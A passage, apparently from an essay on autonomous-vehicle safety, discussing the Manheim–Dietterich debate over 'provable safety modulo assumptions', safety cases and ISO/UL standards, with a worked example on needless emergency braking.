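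Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car and for events such as lightning strikes. The corrected sentence is closer to what RSS guarantees, but it is still too strong. A car with perfect sensors may cause a crash if it brakes too late on black ice or has a faulty map. Manheim reasonably assigns slippery roads to traditional engineering analysis, but the claim then depends on that analysis as well as on the sensors.

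Tom Dietterich concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Safety engineers traditionally combine the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and landing gear. Dietterich argued that this method is hard to extend to perception, because the system would have to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. He considers that problem solved for situations that resemble the training data. For unfamiliar ones, the system must represent the world in a way that separates new things from known ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. He also mentioned the difficulty of predicting what toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles will do.

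Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it undermined the narrower goal of cars that don't cause accidents. He compared that goal to computer security, where verified code can rule out certain technical attacks even though it can't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. He argued that demanding a solution to both problems at once would delay progress on the one that engineers can solve.

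The comparison works for the planner, since a proof that it obeys RSS is useful even if perception remains unproved, but it works less well for the whole car. The code isn't meant to prevent attackers from tricking employees, but a car must detect pedestrians to avoid causing accidents. Dietterich's objection therefore applies to the narrow goal too. In the calculation above, unfamiliar objects raise the probability that an assumption fails, and component tests can't reliably limit how high that probability could be.

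Dietterich and Manheim ended up closer to agreement than they began. Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved if the proof's assumptions hold, and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim added the phrase to the title.

### Safety cases and standards

Engineers usually combine proofs with other evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the definition from an international standard: a reasoned, auditable document that supports a claim with arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. If one component relies on information from another, its assumptions about that information become claims in the other component's case. For a car with a verified planner, part of the result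 might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner keeps a safe distance from everything on the object list | Machine-checked proof | A model that leaves out real situations |
| The onboard software behaves like the proved model | Runtime monitor and software tests | A command that works differently from its description |
| The object list rarely hides a danger | Labelled recordings and road tests | Unfamiliar objects and errors in the labels |
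| The brakes achieve the assumed rate | Track tests and maintenance records | Ice or worn tyres |

The proof is strong evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the third. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests conservative Bayesian inference as one way to combine confidence gained before road testing with evidence from the miles driven. A company can also build up its claim in stages. Rushby and colleagues describe certifying a small fleet for, say, six months and then using its record to justify a larger fleet for the next six.

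ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, which includes most perception errors. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components. Salako and Muhammad describe ANSI/UL 4600 as a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about self-driving systems. A proof can be part of that evidence, but its assumptions also need supporting evidence.

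*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* summarizes the process in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Developers identify hazards, set a limit for acceptable remaining risk, and look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They then test the system in known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads for long periods. After release, they must keep checking whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

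A proof helps most with known scenarios, where it can cover every combination of speeds and distances that the model allows, but it can't reveal scenarios missing from the model. The review examined many ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

ISO 21448 also treats needless braking as a hazard, even though a following driver may be legally at fault for the resulting crash. In its worked example, an automatic emergency brake must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers had one such collision per million miles, the developer would need about three million miles without needless braking to be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit. The limit is cautious because most needless braking doesn't lead to a crash. A company with an RSS-based check could apply the same test to its ghost objects, since the proof that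 the car never hits anything ahead of it doesn't limit how often they appear.
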